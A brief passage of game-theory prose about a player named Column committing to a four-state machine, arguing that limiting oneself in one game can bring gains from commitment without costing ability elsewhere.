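A player needs her abilities most when choosing the limit, as Column did when he chose his four-state machine. If he can build such a machine for one game only, he gains from the commitment without becoming less capable elsewhere.
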